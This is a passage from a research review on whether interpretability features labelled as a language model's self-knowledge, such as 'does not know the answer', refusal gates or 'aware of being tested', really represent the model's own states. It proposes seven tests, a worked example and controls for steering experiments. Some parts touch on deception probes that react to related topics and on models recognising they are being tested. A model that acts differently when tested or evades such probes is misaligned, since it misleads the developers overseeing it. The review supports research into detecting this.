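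The individual features don't supply that process. The gates fire before "no" in ordinary prose and are active by default when Gemma is about to deny an injection. A drop in their activation could indicate that something is wrong, or only that "No" has become less likely. The carriers mostly represent the injected topic or a manner of speaking. If anything represents the disturbance itself, it is the combined effect of hundreds of thousands of carriers on the gates, and the experiments measured only how that effect changes one answer.

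The component reading therefore fits these features best. They are part of a process that distinguishes altered runs from unaltered ones, and the evidence for their role is better than for most features in this report because it includes interventions in both directions. They would support self-representation only if the same signal also affected other things that depend on the state of the network, such as how much the model relies on its next calculation. It would also help to measure the gates while asking the model about hands and cows. If the injection suppresses the gates just as much during those questions, they are part of a general mechanism for saying no.

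### States that nobody injected

Zou and colleagues injected vectors three to six times as long as the activation they were altering, which is far outside the normal range. If the two are perpendicular, the resulting vector has a cosine similarity of 0.95 to 0.99 with the injected direction, so the injected concept has practically replaced the original activation. In two of their three models, injection worked best at the first layer, where the activation is still close to the input word. Detecting a change like that may have little in common with detecting uncertainty or an intention.

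Models also need to be told what to look for. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, injecting a concept raised the rate of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but just 2 of 50 replies suggested awareness of the concept.

Macar and colleagues tested the carry-over more directly. They trained a single vector that, when added to Gemma's activations, raised detection of unfamiliar concepts by 75 percentage points with no false claims. If this had improved some general faculty of self-knowledge, other tasks should have benefited:

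| Task | Gemma 3 27B | With the trained vector |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether answers to questions contain false claims | 49.0% | 49.0% |
| Admitting that a hint changed its answer, general knowledge questions | 37.5% | 21.5% |
| Admitting that a hint changed its answer, hard science questions | 44.6% | 19.4% |
| Noticing that someone else wrote part of its reply | 36.3% | 16.1% |

Gemma got worse at three of the four, and its answers on those three became about half as long. Macar and colleagues think the vector mainly makes the model more assertive. The result shows that better detection of injections can go with worse self-reports elsewhere, but it doesn't show that the original circuit is useless for natural states.

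In another experiment, closer to ordinary use, Lindsey put an out-of-place word, "bread", into Claude's reply and asked whether Claude had meant to say it. Claude usually called it an accident. When he also injected "bread" into the activations before that reply, Claude was more likely to accept the word as its own. Claude therefore seems to use its earlier activations, and not just the transcript, when judging whether it intended a word. However, a trace that represents only bread, and not the model's own state, could produce the same answer. This behaviour was also most sensitive to injections at a different layer from the one that worked best for detecting injected thoughts, which suggests a different mechanism.

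Geiping (2026), in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, points out that models never observe their own internal states during training, so there is little reason to expect them to report those states accurately. He therefore trains models to report states that occur without injection, such as which of 256 sub-networks processed a given word, and says that they can learn this without losing other abilities. This makes it plausible that a network can put some of its natural states into words, but it is not evidence that Gemma's gates already do so, because the models were trained on those particular questions. A first test of whether the gates respond to anything besides an experimenter's vector would be to record them while Gemma reads garbled text or continues a reply that someone else began.

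## What evidence would show that a feature is about the model's own computation

A car's fuel gauge is about the fuel in the tank. The needle moves with the fuel level, the driver relies on it when deciding whether to stop, and it can point to "full" when the tank is empty. Labeling a feature as self-referential means claiming that it represents something about the model, as the gauge represents the fuel level. A successful steering experiment doesn't establish this, because the feature could just as easily be like the fuel pump, which helps move the car but isn't about anything.

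### Information, use and error

*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) turned conditions like these into tests for language models. It counts a pattern of activations as representing a property if the pattern carries information about the property, the model uses that information to do its task, and the pattern could in principle misrepresent the property. In a revised version, Harding calls these conditions building blocks for a theory of representation rather than a full definition, because philosophers disagree about the details.

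One of her examples is BERT, an older Google language model, judging whether sentences are grammatical. Suppose BERT wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room", and a researcher suggests that it mistook "waltzes" for a verb. To check this, the researcher first trains a probe to recover parts of speech from BERT's activations. If the probe works on new sentences, the activations contain this information. The researcher then erases the information. If BERT's judgements get worse, that would show BERT was using it. Finally, the researcher edits the activations for this sentence until the probe classes "waltzes" as a noun. If BERT now accepts the sentence, the original activations had misrepresented the word.

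It is difficult to erase one kind of information without changing the rest. An edit meant to remove information about whether a noun is singular or plural might also distort information about sentence structure, and the researcher would then attribute the result to the wrong property. Harding therefore requires that probes for other properties give the same output before and after the edit, though she expects researchers will have to relax this requirement in practice.

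Harding wrote her conditions for properties of the input, such as a word's part of speech. Applying them to self-referential labels extends them to properties of the network. Her conditions apply to internal states whether or not the model reports them, unlike Lindsey's criteria, which apply to a model's descriptions of itself.

Philosophers disagree most about whether a state must be capable of being wrong to count as a representation. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) treats this condition as redundant for its purposes, and *Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves it out of its criteria. The answer depends partly on what "information" means. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) points out that on the philosopher Fred Dretske's definition, a state carries the information that something is true only if it is true. If representing something were just carrying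 information in this sense, no representation could be wrong.

A feature should count as representing the model's own state only if it could misrepresent that state. This condition excludes features that are merely part of the state, because a part of a state can't misrepresent it. For example, if a feature's activity is part of what refusing consists in, the feature is active only when the model is at least partly refusing. A feature that represents refusal could also be active while the model complies with the request.

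Calling a feature's activation an error also requires knowing what the feature is supposed to represent. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku's "known answer" features were active when it credited Andrej Karpathy with the wrong paper. That was an error if the features represent having the answer, but not if they represent a familiar name. A researcher who prefers the label "known answer" needs other cases in which the features track whether the model has the answer rather than whether the name is familiar. Otherwise, the researcher could dismiss any evidence against the label as a misrepresentation.

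### Concepts and attitudes

A feature can represent a concept without the model believing anything that involves the concept. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) gives the example of a system in which the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active. The system could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Even if we knew the full sentence, we wouldn't know whether the system believes what it describes, has it as a goal, or is only supposing it in order to reason about it. Philosophers call belief, desire and supposition propositional attitudes because each is a way of relating to a proposition.

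The label "aware of being tested" makes a much larger claim than "tests". It is accurate only if the model has the concept of a test, represents the proposition that it is now in one, and believes that proposition. The set of active features is only a list, so it doesn't establish all three. Features for "assistant" and "test" could both be active when the model believes it is being tested, when it has concluded that it isn't, and when it is helping a teaching assistant write a test.

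A network has to record which concepts belong together. Chalmers describes work by Feng and colleagues, whose probes can recover facts such as "Greg lives in Italy" from a model's activations. The probes work because the vectors for a name and a country share certain values when the two belong together. We would learn more from a similar probe that identifies who is being tested than from a feature for tests.

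Some labeled features may not represent a concept. Chalmers discusses the "sycophancy" feature in Claude 3 Sonnet and notes that a system can be sycophantic without activating the concept of sycophancy, or even having it. Similarly, a feature that is active in every refusal might be part of how a model refuses, even when the model isn't activating the concept of refusal. Chalmers allows that a feature could encode an attitude, such as the model's own uncertainty, but he doesn't think published work makes this obvious.

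He also uses a deliberately thin notion of attitude, under which a thermostat represents the temperature and has a goal for it without having a mind. The self-representation reading requires only this notion. A feature could represent that the network has no answer the way a thermostat represents that the room is cold.

### Features with no meaning of their own

Labelling assumes that each feature has one meaning, which a person can work out by studying that feature alone, but some interpretability researchers doubt this. For example, a variable in a computer program might count how many times a loop has run. Anyone who has read the program knows what the variable's value means, but someone who saw only the program's inputs and outputs might find no pattern in it. If a language model has variables like this, we can't label them from the passages that activate them.

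A feature may also have different functions in different contexts. Its strongest activations might suggest a narrow topic, while in one grammatical circuit it marks a noun as plural. The feature's meaning then depends on how later computation uses it, so a single label for all contexts would be misleading.

The model may have no feature at all for the state in question. A chess program can always move its knights correctly without containing any component that stands for the rule. Similarly, a model might behave differently when it lacks an answer without representing anywhere that it lacks one. Even if the model does represent this, an SAE may split the representation among several features or merge it into a more specialised one. For this reason, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues warn in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) against treating an inactive feature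 as a sign that the information is absent.

A label would therefore be safer if it specified the feature's layer, the tokens where it is active and the process it takes part in. For example, "reduces the lookup of facts at the last token of a name" is clumsier than "unknown entity" but much easier to check.

### Seven tests in order

Lamsiyah and colleagues reviewed 138 studies of SAEs in language processing and graded the evidence that different claims need. Two of their four kinds of claim matter most here:

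| Claim | Weak evidence | Moderate evidence | Stronger evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The label describes the feature | Selected passages that activate it | The label predicts activation on new passages | It also survives near misses and separates the feature from similar ones |
| The feature has a role in a mechanism | It is active at the same time, or steering without good controls changes behaviour | A targeted intervention has the predicted effect | The result also survives changed inputs, controls for reconstruction error and tests of other pathways |

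A self-referential label usually makes both claims, plus a third that the table doesn't cover, which is that the feature is about the model and not the text or a character. The following tests address that claim, using lack of an answer as the example:

| Test | What it can exclude |
|---|---|
| Change what the model knows and keep the text | Self-representation, if the feature stays the same; the text reading, if the feature changes |
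| Change the text and keep what the model knows | The text reading, if the feature stays the same; self-representation, if the feature mainly follows the text |
| Change which speaker is ignorant | The character reading, if the feature stays the same; self-representation, if the feature follows the role |
| Find cases where the feature is wrong | The component reading, if several later processes go wrong together |
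| Steer at several strengths, with matched random controls | The text reading, if only answers about the model change; also the possibility that any push would do the same |
| Trace which later components read the feature | The component reading, if different processes use the same information; self-representation, if none do |
| Repeat with another dictionary | None of the four readings, but it excludes a label that depends on one training run |

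The first three tests require only recorded activations, and any of them can make further testing unnecessary. If a feature mainly follows the text, steering with it would tell us little about the model's self-knowledge.

### A worked example

A network computes the same activations every time it processes the same text, so a researcher who wants to change what the model knows without changing the text can use two copies of the network. Suppose she invents 100 people and gives each a birthplace and an occupation. She trains copy A on the birthplaces of 50 people and the occupations of the other 50, and copy B on the remaining facts. Then she asks both copies where each person was born.

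Every question now goes to one copy that can answer it and one that can't. The names are about equally familiar to both copies, so familiarity can't explain a difference. (The training could also shift the feature's direction, so she would have to check that the dictionary still reconstructs both copies well.) She also asks each question in two versions, one plain and one that first mentions that the person's employer has not disclosed their salary. This makes four cells of 100 prompts, and she counts the prompts on which a feature labelled "does not know the answer" fires:

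| | Plain text | Text about undisclosed facts |
|---|---|---|
| The model knows the answer | 5 | 85 |
| The model does not know | 15 | 90 |

To get the effect of the text, she averages each column and subtracts:

$$\frac{85 + 90}{2} - \frac{5 + 15}{2} = 87.5 - 10 = 77.5$$

For the effect of the model's state, she does the same with the rows:

$$\frac{15 + 90}{2} - \frac{5 + 85}{2} = 52.5 - 45 = 7.5$$

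The feature's firing rate rises by 77.5 percentage points when the text mentions undisclosed facts, and by 7.5 points when the model doesn't know the answer. Mentions of undisclosed facts therefore explain the feature's firing far better than its label does.

The state effect is probably not zero. Treating the 400 runs as independent, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 to 14 points, so a paper could truthfully report that the feature responds significantly to what the model knows. The amount of information is a better guide. Harding measures it as mutual information, which is how much the uncertainty about a property $Z$ falls once we know the activation $h$:

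$$I(Z; h) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid h)$$

Both properties are evenly split here, so the feature can give at most 1 bit of information about either. Whether it fires gives roughly 0.49 bits about the text and 0.004 bits about the model's knowledge.

An ordinary study could easily miss this because, in natural text, talk of missing information often accompanies questions that nobody can answer but not easy ones. A researcher who used only those two kinds of prompt would compare the cells with 90 and 5. The feature would distinguish "does not know" from "knows" with an AUROC of 0.925, which would look like strong evidence for the wrong label.

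Here is the same calculation for two other possible features:

| Feature | Knows, plain | Knows, undisclosed | Does not know, plain | Does not know, undisclosed | Text effect | State effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the text | 5 | 85 | 15 | 90 | 77.5 | 7.5 |
| Follows the state | 5 | 10 | 85 | 90 | 5 | 80 |
| Needs both | 5 | 10 | 10 | 85 | 40 | 40 |

The pattern of the feature that follows the state would rule out the text reading but leave the character, component and self-representation readings open. The feature that needs both text and state rarely fires unless both are present, but its two equal average effects suggest that each contributes separately. The four cells should therefore appear alongside the averages.

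### Changing the speaker

A researcher can test the character reading by changing who is supposed to be ignorant without changing which questions the network can answer. She can tell a model that can give a person's birthplace to answer as a small child, or tell one that can't to answer as the person's biographer. She can also have the user say "I don't know where she was born" before asking the question. A feature for the network's own lack of an answer should stay off for the child and on for the biographer, while a feature for an ignorant speaker should do the reverse.

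Inputs like these are useful because they keep the usual cues but change the true answer. *Position* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026) used the same idea to test two published deception probes. It gave them honest examples that kept surface cues from deceptive ones, so any alarm would be false. The probes' developers had already acknowledged that the probes can respond to topics related to deception instead of deception itself.

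### When the feature is wrong

Suppose the feature has passed the tests so far, but fires for one invented person whose birthplace the model can give. If the model declines to answer, the researcher can lower the feature's activation to its usual level for people whose birthplaces the model knows. If the model then gives the right birthplace, the feature caused the mistaken refusal.

This resembles Harding's correction of "waltzes", but the result would be the same if the feature only blocked the answer, as a stuck valve blocks water, without representing that the answer is missing. To tell these apart, the researcher could also ask the model whether it knows the birthplace, and give it a search tool to see whether it looks the birthplace up. If the feature represents a lack of the answer, the model's answer, its report of whether it knows, and its decision to search should all go wrong together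 and recover together. If the feature only blocks the answer, the search should be unaffected.

### Steering with better controls

A feature's activations are a poor guide to what steering with it will do. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) proved in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that activations on natural prompts don't in general determine the effect of an intervention. Steering can move the activation vector in a direction along which it never varies on natural prompts, so those prompts contain no information about how the model would respond.

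They give an example in which Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the feature that their discovery method ranked first had almost no effect. Removing the one ranked 23rd raised the probability of "Turkish" from 0.349 to 0.403, although it changed the activations only a quarter as much. They chose this example after seeing the results, but it fits their broader findings. Across four pairs of models and SAEs, a linear probe correctly predicted whether removing a feature would raise or lower the answer's score in 17–35% of cases.

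They did much better by using the model's gradient $\nabla F$, which gives the sensitivity of the output to a small change in each activation. For an edit $\Delta$, the predicted effect is

$$\alpha = \mathbb{E}[\Delta \cdot \nabla F]$$

This estimate had the right sign in 91–97% of cases. Before starting a full steering experiment, a researcher can therefore use it to check with little compute whether a promising feature is likely to affect the output.

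The edit itself should change only the feature. If the researcher replaces the activation vector with the SAE's edited reconstruction, she also removes everything that the SAE failed to capture. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend keeping that error. For a single feature whose activation changes from $f$ to $f'$, the edit is

$$x_{\text{new}} = x + (f' - f)\,d$$

Choosing $f'$ from values the feature takes naturally also helps, although the edited vector may still be one the model would never produce.

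Steering experiments need many random directions as controls. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) steered stories towards or away from social events at six strengths, and compared the results with one random direction. At the two highest strengths, the random direction changed the rate of social events by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points. The chosen direction still had much larger effects, but the paper acknowledges that one random direction is a limited control. Danilov and colleagues tested 50 random directions per layer in their study of Gemma's assistant character. Depending on the layer, 15–31% of these recognisably changed the text. None of them made the model return to the assistant character in the middle of a role, which makes the features that did so more credible.

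Random directions of equal length may also be too weak a control, as the steering grid of Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen suggested. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) used two stricter controls. One kept the same examples but shuffled their labels before calculating the direction. The other matched how much steering changed the model's output on unrelated prompts. The real directions had an average effect of 0.124 on the paper's scale, while all the controls had effects close to zero. Those directions came from contrasting examples instead of an SAE, but with small changes both controls would also work for SAE features. The paper also cautions that even such a specific effect doesn't mean the direction is the model's only representation of the behaviour.

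Testing a feature at a single steering strength isn't enough because features differ in how much steering they need. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) found that the amount depends partly on how many other features in the dictionary point in similar directions. A feature that has no effect at a strength of 5 may have one at 10.

Searching through many features also produces false positives. If a researcher tests 131,000 features and accepts any result that would occur by chance only 1% of the time, about 1,300 will pass even if none is relevant. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) argues that none of the usual ways of validating features, including steering, controls for this. The simplest protection is to choose the feature on one set of prompts and test it on another.

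None of these controls tests whether the feature is about the model itself. The researcher also has to ask the model whether other people, such as historians, would know the answer. If the feature represents the model's own lack of an answer, steering with it should not change those replies.

### What reads the feature

Editing a direction in a model's activations can change the output through a pathway that the model never uses on its own. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an example by Makelov and colleagues, in which a direction combined two parts. One part correlated with a concept but had no connection to the output, and the other could affect the output but was normally inactive. Editing the direction carried the signal from the first part to the second and changed the model's answer, so the experiment looked like a success even though the unedited model never used that pathway.

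To test a self-referential label, a researcher has to find out which attention heads and MLPs respond to the feature in an ordinary run, then block those connections one at a time. If the feature only affects whether the model outputs "I don't know", it can be explained as part of the mechanism that produces those words, without assuming that it represents the model. Self-representation becomes more plausible if the feature acts through different components to affect whether the model searches, whether it writes "is" or "may be", and how it answers questions about what it knows.

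Removing a feature can also have little effect even if the model normally uses it, because other pathways may take over. In *From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026), GPT-2 Small had to complete sentences with one of two names. Removing a feature for one name reduced the model's preference for that name, but the model still chose correctly on 98% of prompts with 15 such features removed. The features that distinguished names most sharply tended to have weaker effects (a correlation of −0.56).

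When Munigety changed the wording, the features kept firing on the right names but lost much of their effect on the answer. So if a feature was validated on one kind of prompt, seeing it fire on another kind doesn't show that it still affects the answer there. This was a single-author study of a small, old model, and a correlation over so few features is imprecise. It is still worth checking, for every new kind of prompt, whether a feature affects the answer when it fires.

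### A second dictionary

How often a feature reappears depends heavily on the SAE. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained dictionaries of 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B with different random seeds and found that only 30% of the features were shared. They recommend treating a dictionary as a useful way to divide up the activations, not as a list of the features the model uses.

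If a feature has no counterpart in the second dictionary, the researcher should repeat the experiment with the four cells on groups of features in that dictionary, in case the information is split among several features. Another option is to start from a more stable dictionary. Gerasimov and colleagues built dictionaries from features that had reappeared across training runs, and found that reconstruction didn't have to get worse in their setting.

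A successful repeat with a second dictionary and labelling model shows that a feature is stable, but other tests are needed to show what it represents. Two dictionaries trained on the same text can both contain a feature for undisclosed facts, and two labelling models can both wrongly label it "does not know the answer".

### Is the standard too strict?

Hardly any ordinary feature has passed tests like these. Researchers call a feature "Golden Gate Bridge" without looking for cases where it misrepresents a bridge or tracing every part of the model that uses it. *Case Study*, a web page that applies a checklist for scientific validity, places SAE features as a class in its two lowest categories. Demanding so much more evidence for the label "refusing" than for "bridge" would seem unfair, especially in a young field that needs provisional names for what it finds.

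One reply is that the passages that activate a feature are enough to check a label about a bridge, but not a label about what the network knows. Changing what the network knows and then checking its answers only gives the label about knowledge the kind of check that the bridge label already had.

The other reply concerns how people use the labels. If the "aware of being tested" feature actually responds to contrived text, a developer may have misjudged how a model will behave after release, whereas if the bridge feature responds to large orange structures, someone only has to correct a catalogue. Gupta and colleagues take a similar view of research on deception and other human-like failures in AI. They ask for stronger support for claims about internal mechanisms than for claims about behaviour, rather than one standard for every paper.

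The objection is right about some uses. If a feature reliably predicts bad answers on new prompts, a company can use it to flag them without knowing what it represents. Lamsiyah and colleagues also note that a feature can remain useful for control after its mechanistic interpretation has failed. A researcher who can't afford to train two copies of a model can choose a narrower label, such as "fires before refusals", which only has to be tested on new text and can be replaced if better evidence arrives.

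### States that represent themselves

The philosopher Uriah Kriegel has defended a theory that a conscious state is one that represents itself in a suitable way. A feature that passed all seven tests would not meet this definition, because it would represent something other than itself, such as the network's lack of an answer. Such a feature would be closer to what higher-order theories describe, in which a state is conscious when the subject has another state about it.

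Harding's conditions are also hard to apply to a state that represents its own occurrence. Every state carries perfect information about whether it is occurring, so every state trivially meets the information condition. The state also can't misrepresent its own occurrence, because it has to occur to represent anything.

A defender of Kriegel's theory could still use the tests to show that a network has internal states about itself, which would answer the objection that the network represents only text. Interpretability alone would not show that the network is conscious. As Chalmers argues, that may also require a scientific theory of how computational states give rise to experience.
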